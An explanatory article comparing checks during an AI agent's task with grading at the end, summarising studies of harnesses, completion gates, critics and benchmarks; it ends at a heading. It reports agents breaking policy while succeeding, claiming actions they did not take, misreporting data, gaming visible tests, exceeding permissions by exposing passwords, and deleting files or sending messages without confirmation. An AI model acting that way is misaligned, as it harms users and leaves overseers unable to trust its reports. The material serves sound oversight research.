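# Checking AI Work During a Task or Grading It at the End

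## What is the difference between checking during a task and grading at the end?

An AI agent, now usually built on a large language model, carries out a task as a series of actions and reads the result of each before choosing the next. A coding agent, for instance, opens files, edits them, runs commands and reads the error messages. A person or an automated system can check the work between actions, while the agent can still change course, or grade the finished result after the last one. The choice affects which errors are found, how often the agent completes its task, how much it gains by gaming the final grade, and what the checking costs.

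A *step* is one action and what the agent observes as a result, and a *trajectory* is the full record of steps from start to end. A *verifier* is whatever checks the work, such as a test suite, a second model or a person. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the *harness*, gives it tools, runs the actions specified in that text and controls when it may stop. The timing of checks therefore depends largely on how the harness is designed.

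In a *verification loop*, checks run between steps and their results go back to the agent before it continues. Agents do some of this unprompted, though less than one might expect. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, found that after only 6.2 to 13.6 percent of the turns in which their coding agents edited files did a checking command follow before the next edit or the end of the run. (They counted only commands they could recognise as checks, so the true share may be somewhat higher.)

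In *end-of-task grading*, the verifier judges only the finished result, once, after the agent has stopped. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, works this way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that the agent receives an issue report from a popular Python project, and that its solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed.

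A *completion gate* falls between checking during a task and grading at the end. It runs when the agent tries to finish, and it can send the agent back to work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one in its /goal command. The user states a condition, and according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), an evaluator model checks it each time the agent tries to stop. Like a grader, the gate examines supposedly finished work, but the agent can still act on the result.

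### A wrong date at step 2

Suppose a shop exports its orders to a file in which dates run day first, so that 03/04/2026 means 3 April. The owner asks a coding agent for a table of monthly sales, sent to the accountant. The agent takes five steps:

1. It opens the file and reads the first few rows.
2. It writes a function that converts the dates, and assumes that the month comes first.
3. It writes the code that adds up the orders for each month.
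4. It runs the program and saves the table.
5. It emails the table to the accountant and reports that the task is complete.

The order of 3 April now counts towards March. Nothing crashes and the table looks ordinary, because the function swaps the first two numbers in a date when the first is above 12, so 25/04/2026 still comes out as 25 April.

| | Verification loop | Completion gate | End-of-task grading |
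|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier examines | The date function, on the input 03/04/2026 | The saved table, against a known total for April | The saved table, against the correct total for every month |
| When | After step 2, before step 3 | After step 5, when the agent reports completion | After the run has ended |
| What the agent learns | The function returns 4 March instead of 3 April | The April total is wrong | Nothing |
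| What it can still repair | One line, before anything depends on it | The function and the table, but not the email | Nothing; the owner has to start a new attempt |

Catching the error early depends on a test that contains the shop's date format. A linter (a program that scans code for suspicious patterns) or a type checker (which confirms that each function receives and returns the right kind of data) would have missed the error at step 2, because the function still returns a date. If the agent had written the test itself, based on the same misreading, the function would have passed that test too.

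At the completion gate, the agent has more to do because it has to trace a wrong total back to a function it wrote three steps earlier. In longer tasks, later steps may also have adapted to the mistake. Anthropic says that agents in general change their environment and adjust as they go, so mistakes "can propagate and compound". If the agent had noticed at step 4 that the March figure was suspiciously high and added a correction for it, it would have two faults to undo.

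Claude Code takes a snapshot of files before each change so that a user can rewind to an earlier state, but Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that these checkpoints do not cover changes made through shell commands or external processes. A rewind would restore the date function but would not recall the email.

Zhang and colleagues report a similar real case. On a task called regex-log, the coding model MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a search pattern for dates in log lines, but the pattern missed dates that came before the IP address. In the baseline run, the model kept the pattern and failed. In another run, the harness rejected the work as unfinished and prompted the model to continue. The model then found its assumption about the order, removed it and passed. In a third run, a separate critic model tested the pattern on a line with the date first and reported the failure, and MiniMax-M2.5 again repaired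 the pattern. The researchers picked these runs as illustrations, so the runs show that catching an error late can rescue a task, but not how often it does. It also helped that the faulty pattern had not yet been used outside the test environment.

### Guiding, blocking and scoring

The same test can serve quite different purposes, depending on what the harness does with the answer.

A check during a task can guide the next step. Claude Code lets developers attach "hooks", scripts or other handlers that run automatically at fixed points in a session. One kind runs just after an action and returns feedback to the model. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, any files written, commands executed or network requests sent have already taken effect by the time such a hook runs, so the feedback can only change what comes next. Guidance can also be gentler. After an edit, some of the harnesses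 that Zhang and colleagues built remind the agent to check its recent changes before it goes on, without reporting any finding.

A check can also block an action, and this is the only use of a check that protects against a step nobody can reverse. A different kind of hook runs before an action and can stop it. The example in Anthropic's reference blocks a shell command that would delete a whole directory and shows the model the reason. In the shop, a hook like this on the email command could have held the message until the April total was right.

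A verifier can mistakenly pass bad work (a *miss*) or reject good work (a *false alarm*). A false alarm in feedback wastes some of the agent's effort, but a false alarm in a gate can trap the agent in a task it has already finished. Claude Code therefore limits how often its gates can block. After a stop hook has sent the agent back eight times in a row, the harness overrides the hook and ends the turn. The count restarts whenever the agent uses a tool, so an agent that keeps working can be sent back more than eight times in total.

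The remaining use is to produce a score for a researcher comparing models, a customer choosing one, or a training process that uses the score as a reward, rather than for the agent. Training can reward the final result alone (outcome supervision) or the individual steps (process supervision), and this choice affects both what the model learns and what the developer knows. Scoring does not need to happen in time to help the run, and it is often better that the agent never learns the result. If the agent can run the tests that will grade it, it can shape its work to them. Evaluators therefore distinguish *visible tests*, which the agent can see or run while working, from *held-out tests*, which they reserve for grading.

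### Who checks, and what they judge

Two other choices get mixed up with timing so often that much of the evidence is hard to read without separating them.

An agent can review its own work, a program can test it, an *independent critic* (a separate model that starts in a fresh context) can look for defects, or a person can check it. Any of them can do this during the task or at the end. People usually check at the end, but by default Claude Code asks its user's permission before each action that might modify the system, so the user also checks during the task. Anthropic acknowledges that this check is weak, because after the tenth approval the user is just clicking through.

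Zhang and colleagues sort harness designs by when the harness intervenes, who checks the work and how the work continues. With instructions at the start, reminders during the work and completion gates, the agent checks its own work. Independent reviews add a critic, which can run its own tests in the agent's workspace but cannot change the files, and which reports before the harness accepts the work. A completion gate and a critic's review therefore happen at nearly the same time and differ mainly in who checks. If the critic does better, that is evidence for using a separate checker but little evidence about timing. The paper's comparison of 17 designs isolates the effect of timing only where the checker and the wording of the request stay the same.

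Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* also distinguishes a feedback loop, which runs throughout the task as often as the work requires, from a "verifier subagent", a fresh copy of the model that makes the final check once the work appears to be done. Its fresh context keeps the assumptions behind the code from influencing the check. In the shop, a critic that had not already assumed that months come first might well have read the file correctly, whether it looked after step 2 or step 5.

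The second choice is whether the verifier judges the result, a single action, or the whole trajectory. This varies even among graders that act at the end. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes verifiers automatically, lists what the verifier receives on several benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, the verifier receives the files as the agent left them, and on SWE-bench Verified it receives the repaired code. On τ²-bench, where agents handle customer service, it receives the messages as well as the database before and after. *Veritas* tells its verifiers to rely on the database wherever they can and to consult the messages only for what the database cannot show, because an agent can write that a booking is cancelled without cancelling it.

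*Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) points out, however, that a grader who looks only at answers would rate two agents equal even if one reached the correct answer by sound reasoning and the other by luck. The paper proposes that a language model should also judge the trajectory, the series of steps that led to the answer. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, uses a language model to judge each step in trajectories that sometimes run to hundreds of steps. The model identifies which subgoal the step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible at that point, and whether the step made progress towards it or completed it.

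The judge in *OSWorld-Pro* receives the entire trajectory in one request after the agent has stopped, so this is grading at the end, although it looks like checking during the task. In the shop example, such a judge could identify step 2 as the place where the work went wrong, which can't be seen from the table of totals. That would be useful to a developer, or as a training signal for the next version of the agent, but the accountant would still have the wrong figures. A harness can also judge results during the task, instead of reasoning at the end, by running the full test suite on half-finished code after every edit, while there is still time to act on the results. The shop example mixes the two choices, since its verification loop tests one function and its completion gate tests the finished table.

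### How coding tools combine the timings

Current coding tools run checks several times during a task. Anthropic's guide *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (July 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent gathers context, acts, verifies the result and repeats if necessary. Type checkers, linters, tests and runtime errors already return signals that the model can read, so some verification needs no extra setup. For the rest, the guide suggests that developers write down the checks they keep making by hand and save them as "skills", short instruction files that the agent follows. One example checks that error logs include a request identifier but never the request's contents, and has the agent fix each violation.

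A developer can attach such a check at different points. An embedded check is part of the skill that produces the work. For example, a skill that creates a web page component can end with an instruction to run a linter on the new file and fix any errors before reporting completion. Chained checks run one after another. Members of the Claude Code team use a chain that looks for bugs, simplifies the code and then confirms that the program works from end to end. The guide notes that chains can increase the amount of text the model processes, which is what customers pay for. A standalone check runs only when the developer calls it on existing work, which suits occasional checks like a security scan. A check can also run on every pull request, the proposal to merge a change into the shared code, so that it covers colleagues' work too. The guide advises teams to wait until the check is stable before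 doing this.

Anthropic calls all of these verification loops because the agent checks the work and attempts to fix it in each one, but they run at different times. The embedded linter works much like a completion gate on one part of the job. A pull request review happens after the agent has handed over its work. With Anthropic's own review service, the findings go back to the agent only if the developer tags it in a comment; otherwise a person makes the repair. The guide is product advice and includes no measurements of how well any arrangement works. The placement would have mattered more to the shop's owner than the label, because a date test embedded in the skill that writes import code would have run before the email went out, while the same test on a pull request would have run after it.

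## Which errors does each kind of check catch?

An agent that handles a disputed transaction for a bank must give the customer certain disclosures and then file the dispute correctly. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, grades these duties separately. Its outcome checker checks only the filed dispute, so skipping the disclosures doesn't change the outcome verdict.

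A grader that also read the conversation would notice the omission, but only after the customer had gone without the information. Whether a verifier detects an error depends largely on what it examines, but the agent can prevent or repair the error only if the check comes early enough. Most of the studies below vary what the grader examines but always grade at the end.

### Right results reached by the wrong route

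Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a *corrupt success* if it reaches the correct final state but breaks a rule on the way. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, where an agent serves airline and retail customers under a written policy, and ran each task four times. GPT-5 then judged the complete transcripts. A success counted as corrupt if the agent took an action the policy forbids, misstated the policy, claimed to have done something it had not, misreported data such as a price, ignored the customer's stated wishes, or left a direct question unanswered.

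About 27 percent of GPT-5's successes were corrupt. For Mistral, the share was 76 percent in the retail tasks and 78 percent in the airline tasks. The paper's success rates imply that Kimi's share was roughly 56 percent in retail and 38 percent in airline. Mistral completed more retail tasks than Kimi (68 against 61 percent), but Kimi had more clean successes (27 against 16 percent).

The researchers read all 131 corrupt airline cases and confirmed about 94 to 95 percent of them. That shows how many of the judge's flags were right, but not how many violations it missed. The six faults count equally, so an unanswered question disqualifies a run just as a forbidden refund does. The faults would also need different live checks. GPT-5's most common fault was a forbidden action, which a harness can sometimes block with a fixed rule. Mistral's was false data, such as a miscalculated refund, which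 a verifier would have to catch by comparing each message with the database before the customer sees it.

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, report an even higher rate of faults, but much milder ones. Their tool, AgentPex, extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has language models check finished logs against them. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect score on τ²-bench, 48 contained at least one violation. The most common type was a formatting error. The instructions forbade the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, but Claude did so in 128 of its 140 runs, successful or not. This error probably accounts for most of the 48 runs with violations.

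Other violations were more serious. Claude skipped the required calculator 11 times and did the sums in its reply, and o4-mini made account changes 7 times without verifying the customer's identity. A harness could quite easily enforce the identity rule by refusing account changes until the agent has made the authentication call. Reporting every format breach as well would be a mistake. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers will soon develop alert fatigue if they receive stylistic slips alongside security bypasses.

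Newer models still break rules while reaching the required result. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act on behalf of patients, 921 of 1,974 runs achieved every required outcome, but 254 of these broke at least one procedural rule. In 164 the agent lacked a necessary permission, in 126 it acted or wrote something without evidence, and in 88 it did something prohibited (a run could fall into more than one category). The share of successful runs that broke a rule rose from 11 percent in the easiest setting to 45 percent in the hardest. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, but 36 percent of its completed runs broke a rule, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

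A final grade can favour an agent that breaks a rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) includes office tasks in which the agent can fully meet the goal only by acting on an item it must leave alone. An obedient agent does part of the work and reports why it stopped, so a grade based only on the goal ranks it below an agent that breaks the rule.

Luck is harder to define than rule-breaking. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied coding runs by eight models on SWE-bench Verified. For each task, they merged several passing runs into a map of known routes to a solution. They scored each run on how closely it followed those routes and how orderly its exploring, editing and testing were. They called a passing run a *Lucky Pass* if it scored below a fixed cutoff. Of the 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7 percent) were Lucky Passes, and the share ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5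 to 23.2 percent for GPT-4.1.

The code in a Lucky Pass passed its tests, and the agent may not have broken any rule. In 42 of the 122 Lucky Passes, the agent repeated similar attempts until one worked. In 41, it made only a partial fix, which passed because the tests were too weak. Better tests at the end would catch these just as well as a check during the task. Another 19 were short runs without any verification, which a completion gate could have sent back for testing. In five, the agent explored too much. The last 15 were valid solutions that took an unusual route, so they don't seem lucky.

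An agent can also answer a question correctly by luck. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes an agent that searches only one of the places where a review of an incident might be, then reports that nobody wrote one. The answer may be true, but the agent has not established it. In one of the paper's cases, two language models rated an answer at 0.85 or higher although the agent had never retrieved the document on which the answer depended. A program that compared the answer with the log gave it zero.

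A final grade can also fail work that was done correctly. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a web agent called Fara that found the right holiday rental and stopped at the "Confirm and pay" page, as its developers had trained it to do. Standard grading marked this as a failure, although every step within the agent's permitted scope was correct.

Cao and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues and Sahoo and colleagues all examined finished logs, so their counts are estimates of what checks between steps could find, and probably overestimate it. The judge in *Beyond Task Completion* had the whole transcript and the task's reference solution, and a verifier at step 5 would have neither. No agent in these studies received a warning during its run, so it is also unknown how many would have acted differently.

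### Hidden harm and the start of a failure

An agent can do damage during a task, correct itself and still end with the right result. In *EAIR*, a study of company workflows shared among several agents, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) had an auditing agent read 100 logs from other researchers' systems. In one log, a request for the access token of a single service reached an agent with broader access, which looked up the passwords of all accounts. Passwords for nine services entered the record. A later correction obtained the right token, but the passwords stayed in the record. A grader that checked the token would have found nothing wrong. A grader that compared the database before and after would also have missed the problem, because looking up passwords doesn't change any data.

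When a run fails, the grade alone does not show where the failure started. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes searching logs of dozens or hundreds of steps for the decisive step, the early decision that introduced the error. There may be more than one such step, since *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out that failures often come from several errors that compound. To label a step as the cause, annotators must also judge whether the run would have succeeded with that step corrected, which they usually cannot test.

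High accuracy at finding the step where a run failed can be misleading. On one set of retail runs in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a rule that always named the last step was right 96 percent of the time. Many failures there were omissions, in which the agent gave up, and the labels tended to place these failures at the end of the run.

Checks between steps narrow the search for the cause of a fault. If a test passed after step 2 and fails after step 6, something in steps 3 to 6 broke what it tests. This works only for faults the test covers, so in the shop example, a developer relying on a passing type check at step 2 would have looked in the wrong place.

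### Actions that nobody can undo

Rolling back the agent after a bad final grade would not unsend the shop's email. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which the harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, which is only partly recoverable. An action is irreversible if no other action can compensate for it, or if compensating for it would take too many resources to be practical.

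*Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, takes a snapshot before any destructive action, but asks for human approval before irreversible actions that affect outside systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews more elaborate recovery methods, including some that record an action to offset each remote change. It concludes that, with any of these methods, effects that have already reached outside services still need to be dealt with. Restoring an agent to an earlier point can also lead it to repeat an action that already took effect.

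*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Ways to undo external effects, such as payments or deletions, were even rarer.

Some duties must also be met before the action, and a later check cannot make up for missing them. The grading rules of *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, state that an agent required to get the caller's confirmation before a change does not meet that requirement by summarising the change afterwards.

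Agents do take such actions without pausing. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash did not ask for confirmation when an instruction escalated from archiving one file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. In another test, it sent the key finding of an internal wildlife survey to a media distribution list as an official press release.

A check before deletions and other destructive actions can help keep agents from "correcting" sound work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested this by accusing agents of mistakes they had not made, which led many to change work that was already sound. When the harness withheld destructive actions until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time, the over-correction rate fell from 41.9 to 11.9 across two models and four harnesses. A written rule requiring evidence before any reversal lowered the rate to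 about 13 without blocking anything, so only a small part of the improvement depended on the harness's ability to block actions. Agents also made fewer false confessions under the written rule than when the harness withheld actions.

### What later agents intercepted

One of the simulated workflows that Ma and colleagues built provides better evidence on checking work while it is under way. Agents fill all the roles. A finance manager says in a meeting that he is personally inclined to support a discount, but the pricing committee has not approved it. The information passes through a summary, a sales database, a forecast and a draft email before a sales representative decides whether to write to the customer. At each handoff, the discount's status can drift from "under discussion" towards "approved".

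The researchers ran 150 episodes with ten models, and 96 had a drift signal, meaning that an intermediate document misstated the information. Later agents caught the error in 60 of those 96 episodes (62.5 percent) before it reached the customer. They caught 35 at the sales representative's decision to send, 16 at the draft, 7 at the final email and 2 at a later database entry. The customer still received a false statement about the discount's status in 38 of the 150 episodes.

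A final score would record an intercepted episode as clean, so it would leave out the 60 errors that were caught. It also wouldn't show how much the workflow relied on a single decision point. A company that looked only at customer emails might automate that decision to save time and lose more than half of its interceptions.

Removing the time pressure reduced false statements from 9 to 5 in 30 episodes, but some of that improvement came from agents not sending emails, as the number of unsent emails rose from 9 to 17. In a version that required agents to consult the approver, they did so in 29 of 30 episodes, yet 7 customers still received a false status. The approver's answer did not always get added to documents that other agents had already written.

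The 62.5 percent is not a general success rate for live checks, because the agents that caught the errors had other jobs to do and the study did not compare the same check at different times. In another of the study's workflows, a specialist agent disclosed restricted information to a relay agent, which passed on 70 of the 73 disclosures. A later agent seems more likely to catch a problem if its role gives it a reason to look for one.

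### Errors visible only in the whole

If one function returns a price in cents and another expects euros, each can pass all its own tests. The error appears when the program uses them together, so a test of the finished program can catch it, but checks on the separate parts cannot, however often they run.

Ma and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated compensation payments. Each service agent could pay a customer up to $20 without approval, but the total for one customer could not exceed $40 a quarter. In 47 of 60 episodes, several agents together broke the quarterly cap with payments that would each have passed a check against the agent's own limit.

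A step check can catch this type of error before the final audit, though, if it compares each payment with the running total. In about 69 percent of the episodes that exceeded the cap, the agent whose payment crossed it already had the earlier total in its context. After the researchers repaired the workflow's controls, no total exceeded the cap in 20 new episodes. The cents-and-euros fault gives no early signal, because there is nothing to compare until both functions exist.

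Reading the log misses many failures that examining the result can catch. In the AgentPex study, the evaluator that compared agents' behaviour with their instructions flagged only 48 percent of the runs that had failed on outcome. Some errors, especially wrong database entries, do not reliably show up in the conversation. Sahoo and colleagues likewise found that 54.9 percent of failing coding runs had stayed fairly close to steps that had worked for other agents.

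A sound step can also look wrong until later steps show its purpose. The usual proof that the square root of 2 is irrational begins by supposing that it equals a fraction, which is false. A verifier that checked only whether each line was true would reject the proof there, before reaching the contradiction that justifies the supposition. Similarly, an agent that renames a function breaks the code that calls it until it has updated every call, so a test run in between will fail. The 15 valid but unusual solutions among the Lucky Passes suggest that a verifier trained to expect familiar steps would also flag valid steps as errors.

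The table assumes that the verifier has a test or rule that covers the error, since otherwise no timing helps.

| Type of error | Check during the task | Completion gate | End-of-task grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong part, such as the shop's date function | Catches it before other work depends on it | Catches a wrong result; the agent must trace the cause | Catches a wrong result; repair needs a new attempt |
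| Right result by a forbidden route | Can block the forbidden step | Only if it reads the log, after the breach | Only if it reads the log, after the breach |
| Partial fix that passes weak tests | Only with stronger tests | With stronger tests, and the agent can finish the fix | With stronger tests |
| Harm followed by a correct finish | Can prevent it or limit it | Only if it reads the log | Only if it reads the log |
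| Irreversible action | Can prevent it, if the check runs before the action | Too late, unless the action waits for the gate | Too late |
| False information passed between agents | Can stop it at a handoff | Can stop it before release | Only if it reached the result, or the grader reads the log |
| Permitted actions that together break a shared limit | Only if it tracks the running total | Catches the total, after the actions | Catches the total, after the actions |
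| Parts that pass separately and fail together | Only once the parts exist together | Catches it, and the agent can repair it | Catches it; repair needs a new attempt |
| Sound step that looks wrong at first | Risk of a false alarm | Can judge the step by its use | Can judge the step by its use |

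## Do agents finish more tasks when they check their work along the way?

Agents that check their work along the way usually finish slightly more tasks, but agents that recheck their own work at the end improve by about as much. In the broadest direct comparison, by Zhang and colleagues, the biggest gains came from a separate critic that looked only at finished work. There is therefore better evidence for adding a check than for checking early.

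In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stopped coding agents from running tests. The agents fixed almost as many bugs as they did when they could run tests.

### How the 17 designs work

Zhang and colleagues tested seven coding models: Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.7-Code and MiniMax-M2.5. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to Python projects). Each model was to attempt each task three times under every design and three times in a baseline harness. The baseline didn't prompt agents to check their work, but they could still run tests whenever they chose. In the baseline, the models solved an average of 55.1 percent of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9 percent of the SWE-bench tasks.

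The 17 designs fall into four layers.

**Initial instructions** tell the agent, before it starts, to run its finished work, read the real output and fix whatever is wrong. One version puts them in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the other adds them to the user's request.

**Reminders** during the task prompt the agent to run what it has changed before it continues. One design sends a reminder every third turn after the first edit. Two others send one after each turn that changes a file. All three stop after four reminders.

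**Completion gates** trigger when the model ends a turn without calling a tool, which the harness treats as an attempt to finish. Each of the eight gates sends the agent one message and then accepts its next attempt to stop. The mildest message is a request to reread the changes, and others are requests to run them. The harshest is a false claim that an automated verification pass found the task incomplete, and the harness sends it whether the work is good or bad. Two gates also trigger if the agent is still working after 80 percent of its time limit.

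**Independent review** begins when the agent delivers its work. The critic is always Qwen3.7-Plus. It receives the task and the agent's changes, and in two of the four designs, the full trajectory as well. If the critic approves, the run ends. If it objects, the agent receives the critic's findings and can make repairs, and the harness accepts the next delivery without another review.

### Gains and costs

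The table gives the range of average gains across the designs in each layer, in percentage points. Costs are multiples of the baseline and include the critic and any repairs.

| Layer | Who checks | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Cost on Terminal-Bench | Cost on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | The agent | +1.2 to +3.3 | -1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03 to 1.08 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
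| Reminders | The agent | +3.5 to +5.4 | -0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90 to 1.12 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Completion gates | The agent | +0.7 to +6.0 | -0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60 to 1.76 for gates that reject | 1.48 to 1.56 for gates that reject |
| Independent review | A separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

Reminders changed agents' behaviour far more than their results. When a reminder followed an edit and came as a user message, agents ran a recognisable check within two turns 58 to 72 percent of the time. That is several times the baseline rate given earlier, although the researchers measured the two rates over different stretches of the run. But the checks did not always test the right thing. After a reminder, Kimi-K2.7-Code confirmed that a document compiled without layout warnings but missed that some of its word substitutions broke the task's rules. DeepSeek V4-Flash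 confirmed that its faster database query returned the right rows, but the query still failed the grader's speed requirement.

Agents that received reminders also wrote less, with average output falling by 14 to 25 percent on Terminal-Bench and by 7 to 10 percent on SWE-bench. They may have avoided rework by catching mistakes before building on them, but the study did not test that explanation.

Agents did the most extra work when a gate rejected their finished work. After a rejection in the form of a user message, the typical agent took another 12 to 19 steps, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to reread its changes, and it edited files in 86 to 96 percent of the runs that received the message. Many of those runs had probably already solved the task, so the agent spent money responding to a false alarm. Surprisingly, these gates still raised accuracy on both benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues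 nevertheless advise against self-checking at completion because of the cost.

The critic cost less partly because it reopened work only when it flagged a problem, and partly because its model was about a fifth of the price of Qwen3.7-Max. On Terminal-Bench, accuracy rose from 62.7 percent with one round of review to 65.6 percent with two, and to 65.8 percent with four critics working separately. The second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's accuracy from 59.5 to 70.2 percent but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7 to 58.3 percent.

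Zhang and colleagues also built VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks with visible or interactive results, such as a playable game or an adjustable 3D lamp. Human raters compared each result with a baseline, without knowing which was which. The score is the percentage of comparisons a design won minus the percentage it lost. Initial instructions and reminders both scored -3.2, and the one gate tested scored +2.7. The four critic designs scored between +13.2 and +23.8, and the best one required the critic to look at the rendered result.

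Much of that advantage comes from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, which scored between +71 and +92 with a critic. Without that model, the critics' average falls to between +3.6 and +12.7, which is still better than the other layers.

### A repair and a breakage

The paper includes paired runs that show how a check can help an agent complete a task or cause it to fail. On a task called cobol-modernization, Qwen3.7-Max had to rewrite an old COBOL program in Python so that it produced identical files. The Python program passed the model's own tests. The critic then tried a purchase larger than the buyer's balance and found that the Python program wrote a minus sign, which made the record one character too long. The COBOL program left the sign out because its balance field has no room for one. Qwen3.7-Max reproduced the problem, fixed the number format and passed. In the baseline run, it declared success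 after its own comparisons but failed the task.

The breakage happened on git-multibranch, a task to build a server that publishes two branches of a code repository as web pages. Kimi-K2.7-Code built the server, tested it and reported that it worked. A gate then prompted it to double-check by using the server as a real user would. The agent wrote new tests that pushed trial text to the published branches. It left that text there and failed the task. In the baseline run, the agent restored the required text before it finished, and passed. The server probably worked before the recheck, but nobody graded it at that point.

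Qwen3.7-Max failed the same task in a similar way after an initial instruction to verify its work. It deleted the repository to prepare for another test and lost the script that published the pages. An agent that tests the live result can damage it. Zhang and colleagues told their critics to keep trial files in a temporary folder and never to modify the work. These rules would also suit agents that check their own work.

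### How much of this could be chance

The study used about 30 tasks from each benchmark, so one model's score under one design comes from roughly 90 runs. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between two designs (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the success rate and *n* is the number of runs per design. With *p* = 0.55 and *n* = 90, this is about 7 percentage points. For an average over seven models, it is about 3 points.

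By that standard, most results for single models are weak evidence. Periodic reminders raised Qwen3.7-Max's Terminal-Bench score by 10.7 points and lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's by 1.2, and chance could explain much of that gap. The average gains from reminders are less than two standard errors from zero. The average gains from critics on Terminal-Bench are two to three standard errors above zero, which is reasonable evidence that critics help. The best critic beat the best gate by only 3.5 points there and by 0.4 on SWE-bench, so it is much less certain which of the two works better than how much their costs differ.

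The runs weren't independent either. All seven models worked on the same tasks, so a few tasks that happened to suit critics could raise the average for every model. Nearly all of the designs also share the same baseline figures, so a baseline that was low by chance would raise their results together. Thirty of the 34 average results are positive, but this is weaker evidence for checking in general than it would be if the runs were independent.

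The choice of tasks probably makes the gains larger than they would be on the full benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues wanted a balance of easy, medium and hard tasks, and after seeing baseline results on SWE-bench, they adjusted the set to include tasks with room for improvement. If they reused those runs as the baseline, agents would have done better on a second attempt at some tasks they had failed by bad luck, even without any new check.

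Kimi-K2.7-Code also strongly affects the critics' SWE-bench results, since it gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points. Without it, the critics' average gains fall to between 1.9 and 4.8 points, all below the best gate's 6.7.

The strongest closed models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, were not among the seven. These models might gain less from checking because they make fewer mistakes, or more because they use criticism better.

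### Timing and independence

The critic's single check at the end produced a larger gain than the reminders along the way, but the critic was also a separate model with a fresh context and much longer instructions than the reminders contained. It gave the agent feedback only when it had found a defect, and it identified that defect instead of giving general advice. Any of these differences could explain the larger gain, so the results don't establish that one thorough check at the end works better than several small ones along the way.

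The self-checking designs in the next table come closer to isolating the effect of timing, because the designs in each group use the same type of message and identical or nearly identical requests.

| What the agent is asked to do | When the request arrives | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the changes and read the output (system message) | After each edit, up to four times | +3.5 | +3.6 |
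| Run the changes and read the output (system message) | When the agent tries to finish | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| Use the work as a real user would (user message) | With the original task | +1.2 | -1.1 |
| Use the work as a real user would (user message) | When the agent tries to finish | +4.1 | -0.3 |
| Use the work as a real user would (user message) | At the finish, or after 80 percent of the time | +4.8 | +4.1 |
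| Keep working, because the task is not complete (user message) | When the agent tries to finish | +2.1 | +4.1 |
| Keep working, because the task is not complete (user message) | At the finish, or after 80 percent of the time | +6.0 | +6.2 |

The first two rows are the study's closest test of this section's question. Checking after each edit did slightly worse on one benchmark and slightly better on the other, and both differences could be due to chance. An agent that checks its own work seems to gain about as much whether it checks during the task or at the end, although a benefit of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

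The earlier gates did better than their later versions in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.4 points. This may be partly because many runs never finished. On Terminal-Bench, only 57 percent of DeepSeek V4-Pro's runs and 52 percent of Kimi-K2.7-Code's reached the gate that rejected their work. The others presumably ran out of time, and a check that runs only when the agent finishes can't help them. With the early trigger, DeepSeek V4-Pro's gain from the rejecting gate rose from 3.6 to 17.9 points. This suggests that a check should leave time for repairs, but not that the agent needs one after every step.

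A critic can also find a real problem too late for the agent to fix it. On a task about cancelling background jobs, GLM-5.2's critic confirmed that cleanup code did not finish after a cancellation, but the 45-minute limit expired before the agent had fixed the problem.

*PhysCodeGym* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar on tasks where agents recreate the motion in a video with the 3D program Blender, which they may launch at most 20 times. On two tasks chosen as illustrations, the researchers compared two runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Claude Code with two in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In Claude Code, the agent made its last repairs after using up its launches and never successfully ran the repaired code, and both runs scored zero for reproducing the events in the video. In Codex, it ran and inspected its final versions, and scored 1 and 0.857. Codex also gave the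 agent stronger instructions to test, including a reminder to save the last launch for validation, so the timing of its checks may not fully explain the difference.

### A critic that interrupts

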